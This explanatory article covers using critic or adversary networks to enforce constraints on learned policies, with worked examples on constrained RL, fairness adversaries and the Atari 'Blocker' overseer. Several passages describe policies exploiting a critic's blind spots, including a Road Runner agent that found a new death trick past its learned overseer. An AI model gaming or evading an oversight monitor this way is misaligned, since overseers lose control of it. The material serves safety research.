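# Training a second network to enforce constraints on a learned decision-maker

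## How one network is trained to hold another to a constraint

A learned decision-maker is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples or from trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It may steer a robot, score loan applications or write text. Training pushes it towards a goal, but the people who deploy it nearly always want it to meet other requirements too. For example, a robot should reach a shelf without hitting anyone. One way to enforce such a constraint is to train a second neural network to detect when the first violates it, and to use the second network's output to shape or stop what the first does. Fairness researchers, roboticists and developers of language models have all built versions of this method under different names.

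Suppose a parcel company uses a learned program to choose routes for its vans and rewards it for quick deliveries. The company also requires vans to stay off the pavement, which a reward for speed does not teach. So its staff use dashcam recordings to mark the trips on which a van mounted the kerb, then train a second network on those labels to predict how likely this is on a proposed route. The route program is the *primary model*, also called the *policy* because it chooses actions step by step. The pavement rule is the *constraint*, a condition separate from the reward. The second network is the *critic* (in fairness research, the *adversary*), and the probability it outputs is a *cost*, a number for how far an action violates the constraint or how likely it is to do so.

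The critic can miss a violation (a *false negative*) or flag acceptable driving (a *false positive*).

### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, usually describes its task as a Markov decision process: at each step the policy observes a state and picks an action, and the two together determine the reward and the odds of each next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost to every step and a limit on the total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Altman. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the limit. The problem is then

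maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to an average over many runs. A policy can respect it and still put a van on the pavement this afternoon.

The company could subtract a fixed penalty for each violation instead, but somebody would have to guess the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on the roads. The usual solution leaves that number to the training process. It replaces the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

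L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets the penalty per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and the multiplier to minimize it. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves, for its own setting, that this max-min problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem and that the best multiplier lies within a known finite range.

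With a learned critic, training repeats three updates. Developers run the current policy, record what happened, and adjust the critic so that its predictions match the recorded costs. They then adjust the policy towards actions with a high reward minus λ times the predicted cost. Last, they compare the cost with the limit and move the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. According to *CSPO* (2026), this scheme underlies many of the algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. The critic needs fresh data in every round because each change in the policy changes the situations that arise. Otherwise the critic ends up judging cases unlike those it learned from, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

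The convergence proofs assume that the critic adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the multiplier stays almost constant while the policy learns. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, examined the default settings of three reference codebases and found the policy and multiplier in the opposite order, with a nominal step size for the multiplier more than a hundred times that for the policy. The motive is practical, since a slow multiplier leaves a constraint violated for a long time, but the proofs do not cover these defaults.

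### Two routes

Suppose the safe route earns a reward of 6 and never violates the constraint. A shortcut earns 10, but the van mounts the pavement on 20% of the trips that use it. The limit is 5% of all trips. If the policy takes the shortcut with probability p, the expected reward is 6 + 4p and the probability of mounting the pavement is 0.2p. The expected reward grows with p, so the best policy takes the shortcut as often as the limit allows. Setting 0.2p = 0.05 gives p = 0.25 and an expected reward of 7.

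The Lagrangian for this example, rearranged, is

L = 6 + 0.05λ + p (4 − 0.2λ).

When λ is below 20, the last bracket is positive, so the policy does best by always taking the shortcut. When λ is above 20, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 20, the two routes are equally good, and L equals 7 for every p. So 20 is the correct value of λ, but it does not by itself determine the probability 0.25.

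Such ties are common. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a problem without constraints always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained problem often needs one that does. Both can be true only if several policies tie at the best multiplier. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy has to randomise in no more states than there are constraints.

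When the shortcut and the safe route tie at λ = 20, the alternating updates switch back and forth between them. If the policy adapts fully in each round, it takes the shortcut every time when λ is just under 20, which exceeds the limit by 15 percentage points and raises the multiplier. When λ is above 20, the policy keeps to the safe route, which is 5 points below the limit, and the multiplier falls by a third as much. Three safe rounds therefore undo one risky round, so the policy takes the shortcut in one round out of four. The average violation rate over these rounds equals the limit, but a company that stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a rate of either 0% or 20%.

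Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same switching in a small task where an agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. After the multiplier crossed its threshold, the policy took roughly 8,000 more runs to switch, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. To remedy this, they keep updating the multiplier after deployment and give the policy its current value as an input. Ding (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, instead damps the oscillation by adding terms to both updates, so that the policy itself converges, not only its average over training.

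### What the critic's mistakes do

The reasoning so far assumes a correct cost. If the policy and the multiplier both rely on a critic that misses half the violations, the predicted cost of the shortcut is 10% instead of 20%, so the limit appears to allow p = 0.5. The true violation rate is then 10%, twice what the company permitted, while the predicted rate is still 5%.

False positives have the opposite effect, making the policy more cautious than the constraint requires. If the critic catches every violation but also flags a quarter of the harmless trips on the shortcut, the predicted cost is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy then takes the shortcut one time in eight. The true violation rate drops to 2.5%, which is lower than the company required, but the reward falls from 7 to 6.5, so the company loses money.

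Where the critic's errors lie matters more than how many there are. Suppose there is a second shortcut that also has a reward of 10 and also leads to a violation on 20% of trips. The critic is accurate on the first shortcut but predicts no violations on the second. The policy then switches entirely to the second shortcut, the multiplier drops to zero, and the true violation rate is 20%.

On a test set with equal numbers of violations from each shortcut, both critics miss half, yet the violation rate after training is 20% with the blind critic and 10% with the other. If the test set instead consists of old trips, on which vans seldom used the second shortcut, that route might account for only 2 of every 100 recorded violations. The blind critic then catches 98% of the violations in the test, but the rate after training is still 20%. A critic's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does not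 determine the violation rate after training. The test weights each error by how often it came up in past behaviour, while training steers the policy towards the errors that increase its reward.

In the three codebases that Baelde examined, the policy learns from the critic, but the multiplier is updated from the cost that the environment records, which provides a partial safeguard. In the example, if the critic misses half the violations, the multiplier climbs to 40 instead of 20 and the average violation rate returns to 5%. The safeguard fails with the blind critic because any multiplier times a predicted cost of zero is zero, so the multiplier rises without end and the policy doesn't change. The safeguard also requires a count of true violations during training, and developers often want a critic because they can't get that count.

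Using two separate signals also has a drawback. When conditions change in a regular cycle, as traffic does over a day, the critic averages over the cycle while the recorded cost rises and falls with it. Baelde showed that this mismatch can make the multiplier oscillate persistently. The oscillation occurred in 29 of 50 runs on a deliberately simple one-step task, and in none of the 25 comparable runs where the critic also received the phase of the cycle. It lowered the reward, but the constraint was still satisfied on average. Baelde advises using one estimate for both updates. The critic's bias then returns and shifts the limit that training enforces, but developers who have recorded violations can use them to measure the shift and adjust the target to compensate.

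A learned cost critic also tends to err in the harmful direction, by underestimating cost. Suppose two routes each have a true cost of 20%, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Each estimate is right on average, but if a policy picks the route with the lower estimate, that estimate is 10% three times out of four and averages 15%. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* by comparing critics' estimates with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics underestimated costs consistently and by a wide margin, both with a Lagrangian method and with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, which limits the violation at each update without learning a multiplier as the Lagrangian method does.

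Such errors matter little in a reward critic as long as it ranks the actions correctly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a cost critic's values must themselves be accurate, because training compares them with a limit. Its remedy is to train several critics and use their average plus a multiple of their disagreement, which leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from. Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states that the policy has visited and raise the predicted cost of anything similar, which reduced violations in their experiments with little loss of reward. Both remedies can fail when the labels are incomplete. Several critics trained on the same labels may all predict a low cost for the second shortcut, and a memory of unsafe states doesn't help if nobody recorded those states as unsafe.

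### Training signal, block or filter

So far the critic has supplied a term in the training loss, so it affects the primary model only during training, and the company can switch it off afterwards. This use is also the most likely to exploit the critic's errors, because thousands of updates all push the primary model towards low predicted cost.

A critic can instead stay in place during operation and block single actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety layer for a wireless network with drones. The policy proposes a move, and the layer corrects it if it would break a limit on battery, collisions or delay. That layer consists of formulas and rules, but a trained critic can do the same job. Blocking actions enforces a different constraint from the one in the Lagrangian. If the company forbids any route with a predicted violation rate above 5%, the policy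 can never take the shortcut, and it earns 6 with no violations instead of 7 with a few. The critic that misses half the violations still predicts 10% for the shortcut and blocks it, so the error that doubled the violation rate in training does no harm here. The blind critic still allows the second shortcut.

The remaining use is to filter finished outputs, such as a written answer or a complete plan for the day. If 20 of 100 plans break the rule and the filter stops 10 of those and no others, the company releases 90 plans, about 11% of which break the rule. Here the error rate from testing is a fairly good estimate of the error rate in use, provided that the new outputs resemble the test set and no one has trained the primary model to get past the filter. Users can break the first condition by trying many requests until one gets through. False positives are also more visible here, because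 each one withholds an acceptable output from someone who wanted it.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Much of this literature uses "adversarial" in two senses. In one, the two networks have opposed objectives. For example, a fairness adversary is trained to guess a person's sex from the primary model's output, while the primary model is trained to make the guess fail. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trained an adversary of this kind that changes how the simulated environment responds, within set bounds, rather than judging the policy. The adversary minimises the same Lagrangian that the policy maximises.

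In the other sense, an *attacker*, either a person or a program, searches for cases where a model or a critic fails, and developers add those cases to the training data. One team trained an injury classifier this way, using human attackers. Training networks with opposed objectives does not guarantee that such a search took place.

An ordinary cost critic is adversarial in neither sense, because it is trained only to predict costs accurately. The opposed players in the Lagrangian are the policy and the multiplier. Training the policy can still have much the same effect as an attack on the critic, because it finds behavior whose cost the critic underestimates. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) applies it to two alternating stages in the training of a single policy, one that raises reward under a cost limit and one that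 cuts cost while maintaining the reward.

### Transfer to another agent, task or rule

Labels are expensive, so developers want to reuse critics. *Transfer across agents* means using a critic on a different primary model, such as a new route program from another supplier. *Transfer across tasks* keeps the constraint but changes the job, for instance from delivering parcels in one town to delivering furniture in the next. *Transfer across rules* changes the constraint itself. The cleanest test uses a *held-out rule*, which the developers excluded entirely from the critic's training.

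A critic that works well with one agent can work poorly with another. There is evidence for this from reward models, which resemble critics in that they score a language model's answers during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. Those answers differ between language models, so a reward model that trains one well can be almost useless for another. The result concerns the speed of learning rather than missed violations, but it is a reason not to judge a critic apart from the model it will train.

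A critic that transfers well in one way may not transfer well in another. A critic that has in effect memorised the street where vans mount the kerb can judge any route program in that town but fails in the next town. One that recognises pavements on camera may work in both towns, but it cannot detect speeding. One that reads a written rule alongside a trip log might handle a new rule if the logs come from the cautious program it was trained on, but miss violations by a bolder program whose driving is unlike anything in its training data.

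## A fairness adversary that guesses a protected attribute

A bank that wants its loan model to treat men and women equally can't train a critic on individually labelled violations, as the parcel company did, because no single refusal shows unequal treatment. The constraint applies to the pattern of decisions across both groups. The fairness adversary instead tries to guess each applicant's sex, the *protected attribute* (a trait that should not influence the decisions), from the loan model's output. If it guesses better than chance, the output carries information about sex that training should remove.

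*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) presented a version of the method that later researchers adopted as a standard baseline. Ŷ is the primary model's output, Y is the true outcome (whether the applicant would repay) and Z is the protected attribute. The adversary's inputs depend on which definition of fairness the bank wants to enforce.

*Demographic parity* requires Ŷ to be independent of Z, so that the bank approves the same share of men and women. To enforce this, the adversary receives only Ŷ. *Equality of odds* requires this independence among people with the same true outcome Y, so that the bank approves men and women who would repay at the same rate, and likewise men and women who would not. The adversary then receives both Ŷ and Y. If more men than women would repay, Y alone helps the adversary guess sex, and the primary model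 can't change that. It can only remove the extra help that Ŷ gives, and once it has, equality of odds holds. A weaker definition, *equality of opportunity*, requires independence for only one outcome, so developers train the adversary only on people with that outcome.

In each case the adversary receives the primary model's continuous output, such as a probability of 0.73, rather than the final yes or no, because the training signal has to pass back through this output to the primary model's weights. A hard threshold would block that signal.

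### The update rule

Each step of training adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce its loss L_A, which measures how badly it guesses Z. The primary model has a loss L_P for its errors in predicting Y. Let g be the gradient of L_P and h the gradient of L_A, both with respect to the primary model's weights. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training normally moves the weights the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues move them opposite to

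g − proj_h(g) − αh,

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α is a positive number.

Suppose g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. A step against g alone changes the weights by (−3, −1). This improves the predictions, but it also reduces the adversary's loss, making sex easier to guess, because the step goes against h. Subtracting αh alone doesn't prevent this, since g − h = (2, 1) and the step (−2, −1) still goes against h. The projection term removes the whole component of g along h and leaves (0, 1). A step of (0, −1) improves the predictions and, for small steps, doesn't change the adversary's loss. Subtracting αh as well gives (−1, 1) and a step of (1, −1), which raises the adversary's loss. In this example it also makes the predictions slightly worse, because the two aims conflict.

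Without the last term, nothing would push the primary model to remove information about Z already in its output. Zhang and colleagues add that the gradients are noisy estimates from small samples, so the weights would probably still drift towards helping the adversary. α serves the same purpose as the Lagrange multiplier, except that developers choose its value in advance.

### Why a failed guess implies fairness

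The argument uses cross-entropy, a loss that averages −log of the probability the adversary gave to the correct answer. An adversary that ignores Ŷ does best by always predicting the overall shares of men and women. Its loss is H(Z), the entropy of Z, which is 1 bit if the shares are equal. An adversary that makes the best possible use of Ŷ has loss H(Z|Ŷ), the entropy that remains once Ŷ is known. This cannot exceed H(Z), and the two are equal only when Ŷ and Z are independent. So if the best possible adversary has a loss of H(Z), demographic parity holds. The argument for equality of odds is the same, with H(Z|Ŷ,Y) in place of H(Z|Ŷ) and H(Z|Y) in place of H(Z).

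An adversary that falls a little short of the optimum can miss a large disparity. Suppose half the applicants are men, and the bank approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Men then make up two thirds of the approved applicants and 36% of those refused. This gap of 30 percentage points in approval rates lowers the best adversary's loss by only 7%, from 1 bit to 0.93 bits.

A separate proposition addresses whether training reaches this point. It assumes that some setting of the primary model's weights gives everyone the same output Ŷ, and that the adversary can ignore Ŷ. If both networks converge, the adversary's loss cannot be higher than it would be if it ignored Ŷ, because its weights would otherwise move to a setting that does so. The loss also cannot be lower than it would be against a constant output, because the primary model would otherwise move towards producing one. These two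 levels are equal, so access to Ŷ does not lower the adversary's loss.

The proof requires L_A to be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the primary model's. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They add that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. The entropy argument also requires an adversary that finds the optimal guess and enough data for the adversary's loss on the sample to match its loss on the population.

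### A toy model and a census

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people, each in group r = 0 or r = 1. Each person has a hidden score that is higher on average in group 1. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden score, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is above zero. Ordinary training produced a model that relies on 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r from the inputs would not make the model fair, because u is also higher on average in group 1.

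With an adversary for demographic parity, the model relied on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Since u is r plus noise, u − r is only noise, which has the same distribution in both groups. The model had learned to use the protected attribute, r, to cancel r's influence on u. This correction would be impossible if, for example, a bank hid sex from its model to make it fairer.

Their larger test used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They enforced equality of odds between women and men. Without the adversary, the model wrongly classified 2.5% of lower-earning women and 9.2% of lower-earning men as high earners; with it, the figures were 6.5% and 7.0%. The model missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men without the adversary, and 44.6% and 43.5% with it. The remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant,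 and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

The model's recognition rates for high-earning men and women became equal because it got worse for men, which equality of odds permits. In the published counts for the test data, it recognised 325 of 590 high-earning women before and 327 after, but 222 fewer high-earning men.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". At first the models got stuck and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Raising α with the square root of the number of steps, while shrinking the step size, made the constraint hold more strictly.

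### What a weak adversary misses

Suppose the primary model outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability for every man, and always 0 for every woman. The average is 0 in both groups, so an adversary restricted to linear functions of the output does no better than chance at guessing sex. An adversary that uses the absolute value guesses correctly every time. If the bank approves everyone with an output above 0.5, it approves half the men and none of the women, and the linear adversary does not detect the difference.

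Zhang and colleagues show that a linear adversary can rule out only a linear relationship. For the census data, they therefore built an adversary that could sharpen the continuous output into a near yes-or-no value and treat it differently for high and low earners. A simple design like this is enough when the decision and the attribute each have two values. They left open whether continuous outputs need an adversary as complex as the primary model. In *On the Fairness ROAD*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) later compared a linear adversary with networks of one and three hidden layers on records of law school applicants. The more complex networks tended to give better results.

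A larger network does not resolve the problem, however. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether an adversary's failure during training can be trusted. Its primary models read tweets and either judged the sentiment or predicted whether the tweet mentioned another user. Each model first turned a tweet into a vector of numbers, and the adversary tried to recover the writer's race, gender or age from that vector. The race labels were proxies inferred from dialect and location. The training method reversed the sign of the adversary's training signal before passing it to the primary model, and it used no projection term.

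By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance because the data contained equal numbers from each group. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the primary model and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same vectors from the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, model trained without adversary | Fresh classifier, model trained with adversary |
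|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary had removed some of the information, but far less than one would infer from its own score. On tweets that neither network was trained on, the fresh classifier recovered race from the sentiment model with 59.7% accuracy, up from 56.0%.

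Elazar and Goldberg ruled out some explanations. The adversary had the same capacity as the fresh classifier, so it was not too small to find the pattern. The primary model had not merely memorised how to hide the attribute in its training tweets, because the attribute could be recovered from those too. Restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it a head start brought no improvement, which is evidence against the explanation that it lagged behind a changing model while the fresh classifier could study a frozen one. Rare words, which received few updates in training, may be part of the answer, since the tweets from which fresh classifiers consistently recovered the writer's race contained rarer words than the others.

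Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment model to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. When the researchers made sentiment and race correlated in the training data, as they might be in practice, larger adversaries left more information about race than the standard one. The researchers advise disregarding the adversary's own score and checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

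They test the internal vector, which can contain information about race that the model doesn't use in its decisions. Whether that matters depends on what else people will use the vector for.

### Reusing a fair representation

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduces LAFTR, a method designed for a data owner who sells representations of people to companies. The companies will build their own classifiers, for purposes the owner doesn't know and perhaps with no interest in fairness. The owner trains an encoder, which turns each record into a vector, against an adversary that tries to guess the protected attribute from the vector. If the adversary is good enough, its score limits how unfair any classifier built on the vectors can be.

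No yes-or-no classifier built on the vectors can have a larger gap in approval rates between the two groups than the best adversary's score. An adversary's score is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, minus 1. An adversary can copy any such classifier's decisions, treating each "yes" as a guess that the person belongs to the group with the higher approval rate and each "no" as a guess for the other group. If the approval rates are 60% and 30%, this adversary correctly identifies 60% of the first group and 70% of the second, so it scores 0.3, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best adversary scores at least as high.

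Madras and colleagues train on this score because cross-entropy can skew the adversary's training when one group is much larger than the other. The bound still depends on the best possible adversary, and the trained one may be much weaker. On balanced data, a classifier with 63.1% accuracy, like the one that recovered race in Elazar and Goldberg's test, scores 0.26. Someone could use the vectors it classified to approve one group 26 percentage points more often than the other, even though the adversary performed at close to chance during training.

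To test whether an encoder could be reused, Madras and colleagues trained one on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over or under 70, and the original task was to predict an index of the risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained classifiers on its vectors for ten new tasks, with nothing in this second stage to encourage fairness. Each task was to predict whether a patient would file a claim for a particular group of conditions.

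LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, measured by the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, which equalized odds requires to be zero. Madras and colleagues report that it reduced unfairness by about 20% on average compared with a model trained directly on the data, although their figures for each task average nearer 40%. The results varied widely, with the sum of the two gaps falling from 0.181 to 0.051 for one set of respiratory conditions but only from 0.510 to 0.439 for a set of metabolic conditions. A separate network could still guess age from the vectors with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger age group.

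An adversary that received only the output and the true label, similar to the one used by Zhang and colleagues, did not transfer in this way. On the new tasks it did about as well as a plain fairness penalty and much worse than LAFTR. It had constrained only one set of predictions, so the new classifiers could still use whatever else the vectors contained.

### One definition does not enforce another

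Transfer to a different fairness rule is harder than transfer to a new task, partly because the rules can conflict mathematically. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women would repay a loan. A perfect predictor approves exactly these people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equality of odds, but its approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, which violates demographic parity.

If the bank insists on parity and approves 45% of each group, it must refuse at least a quarter of the men who would repay, and accept at least 21% of the women who would not. Asking for both definitions at once leaves almost nothing. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay and f the rate among those who would not, the same for men and women as equality of odds requires. Parity then demands

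0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f,

which holds only if t = f. The bank would have to approve people who won't repay as often as people who will.

The census results fit this arithmetic. After Zhang and colleagues enforced equality of odds, their model still predicted a high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports the same kind of trade-off for LAFTR on the Adult data. A version trained for demographic parity had a parity gap of only 0.029, but its error-rate gaps summed to 0.244. The version trained for equality of odds reduced that sum to 0.074 but had a parity gap of 0.125. Developers have to choose the fairness definition themselves, because the adversary only enforces the one it is given.

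### Unfairness within subgroups

An average can also hide violations of the chosen definition. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women among applicants under 40, and 40% of men and 60% of women among older applicants. If men and women are each split evenly between the two age groups, half of all men and half of all women get loans. An adversary that sees only the decisions can't guess an applicant's sex better than chance, although the bank treats men and women differently at every age.

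Grari and colleagues found disparities of this kind when they applied the method of Zhang and colleagues to the Adult data and to Compas, a set of records on reoffending. The method reduced the overall gap between groups, and usually the gap within each age band, but unexpectedly large gaps remained in some bands. These bands often had few people, or far more people from one group than the other.

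A bank that knows which subgroups matter could give the adversary each person's age, just as the adversary for equality of odds receives the true outcome. But Grari and colleagues argue that the relevant subgroups are often unknown or disputed. For instance, it may be unclear which jobs the law treats as comparable. Their method, ROAD, adds a third network that weights each training example, giving more weight to those where the adversary easily guesses the protected attribute. The weights average 1 within each protected group, because otherwise most of the correction would fall on the larger group. Another setting limits how unequal the weights can be. Without this limit, the correction jumped from one example to the next until the model gave everyone the same output, which removed all disparity but made the model useless.

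On three datasets, with the overall gap held below 5 percentage points, ROAD mostly achieved the best balance between accuracy and the worst gap in any subgroup. Grari and colleagues also defined subgroups of the law school data in twelve ways, and ROAD's worst gap was almost always smaller than the older method's. Both methods had an accuracy of 0.60 in that comparison, against 0.72 for an unconstrained model. ROAD also performed better under distribution shift. Models trained on the 1994 census performed about equally well on test data from the same period, but ROAD kept a clearly better balance of accuracy and fairness than the alternatives on census data from 2014 and 2015.

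### Stability, and whether the adversary is needed

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments in *FFB* to compare ways of building fairness into training. For most methods, raising the weight on fairness reliably reduced the gap between groups, but adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and changing the weight gave little control over them. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness scores during training. The benchmark used a reversed gradient in place of the projection term, so it doesn't directly test the update rule of Zhang and colleagues, though their remarks about instability are consistent with its results.

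A method with no second network achieved the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, though it did less well on images. It adds a penalty based on a statistical measure of dependence between the output and the protected attribute. Madras and colleagues had already noted that using an optimal adversary that sees only yes-or-no decisions and true labels amounts to adding the fairness gap to the training loss. Developers can calculate that gap directly, so they may not need a second network in this case. An adversary is more useful when it reads an internal representation, because nobody can list in advance every classifier that others might build from it.

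Researchers are still finding new uses for adversaries. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use one to train a fairer replacement for a model that an organisation has already paid experts to validate, while limiting the share of predictions that may change. They report fairness and accuracy comparable to those of existing methods, with fewer changed predictions.

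They also prove that, when only a limited number of decisions may change, making all the changes in one direction brings the ratio of approval rates closest to 1. If a bank approves 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, approving ten more women raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. Approving ten fewer men raises it to 0.67, and approving five more women and five fewer men raises it to 0.71. The proof does not account for accuracy, so the best changes by this measure may be poor lending decisions.

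It is unclear how the adversarial methods now rank. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of baselines, mostly from 2016 to 2019, so beating one of these is weak evidence of how a method ranks among recent work. They also warn that a method suited to one setting may be wrong for another. AIF360, a widely used software toolkit, includes a version of adversarial debiasing. They found that users need advanced knowledge of the field to work out from the documentation which models and data this version accepts, and whether it guarantees fairness.

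## A network that imitates a human overseer in Atari games

In a video game, unlike in lending, a person can often point to the exact decision that breaks a rule. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses such judgements to train a critic called the Blocker.

The goal was for a policy, called the agent, to learn a game without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Reinforcement learning alone can't achieve this. An agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or something similar, so somebody else has to stop the first attempt.

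### From human to Blocker

In HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), the agent proposes an action at each step and a human checks it before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The software records each situation, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it. After about 4.5 hours of human oversight, the researchers trained a second network, the Blocker, to predict these decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and it stays in place permanently.

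The Blocker is a small image-recognition network. It takes the agent's proposed action and an image of the screen as inputs. The image is in colour and has a higher resolution than the greyscale image the agent receives. The Blocker outputs a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers chose this threshold after training, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless moves, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. Suppose the catastrophes in the training data score between 0.3 and 0.99, while a few harmless moves score up to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would let some catastrophes through, while 0.25 would stop them all but also block some harmless moves. A new kind of catastrophe that scored 0.05 would still get through.

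Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird chased by a coyote and must not lose a life on the first level.

All three catastrophes are *locally avoidable*, meaning that a different action just beforehand prevents them. For example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. For locally avoidable catastrophes, the overseer only has to recognise imminent danger and needs no skill at the game. Critics for robots, by contrast, often have to predict violations many steps ahead.

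### An exploit after 16 million frames

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. In this game, an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. The early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new version. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.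 The Blocker presumably failed because this position looks unlike the others in the game. As with the blind critic in the parcel example, random exploration turned up a gap in the critic, and the reward then trained the agent to exploit it.

Saunders and colleagues then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and retrained the network, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

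### Penalising instead of blocking

To find out whether blocking was necessary, the researchers trained other agents with a penalty alone. A human blocked catastrophes at first, but later the agent's catastrophic actions went through and it received a large negative reward. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games. The blocked agents also learned faster and scored higher than the penalized ones.

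The researchers suspected *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it learned because its new training data no longer contains examples of it. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of the penalty, so further updates can undo what it learned. To test this in Pong, they counted how often a blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe, with and without further learning.

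| How the agent chooses actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices didn't reduce its attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning, but switching off learning reduced them with or without randomness. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

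*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and learn from a store of past experience. Once the catastrophes drop out of the store, even a huge penalty for them has no effect. If the store keeps everything, the catastrophes become a tiny share of it.

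Their remedy also uses a second network, but it penalises the agent and blocks nothing. This *fear model* predicts the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. It has its own store of dangerous states, which supplies half of its training examples however rare catastrophes become. When the agent moves to a new state s′, its estimate for the action it took is trained towards

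r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, the middle term is the estimated value of the best next action a′, and λ is a fixed weight that the researchers phase in gradually.

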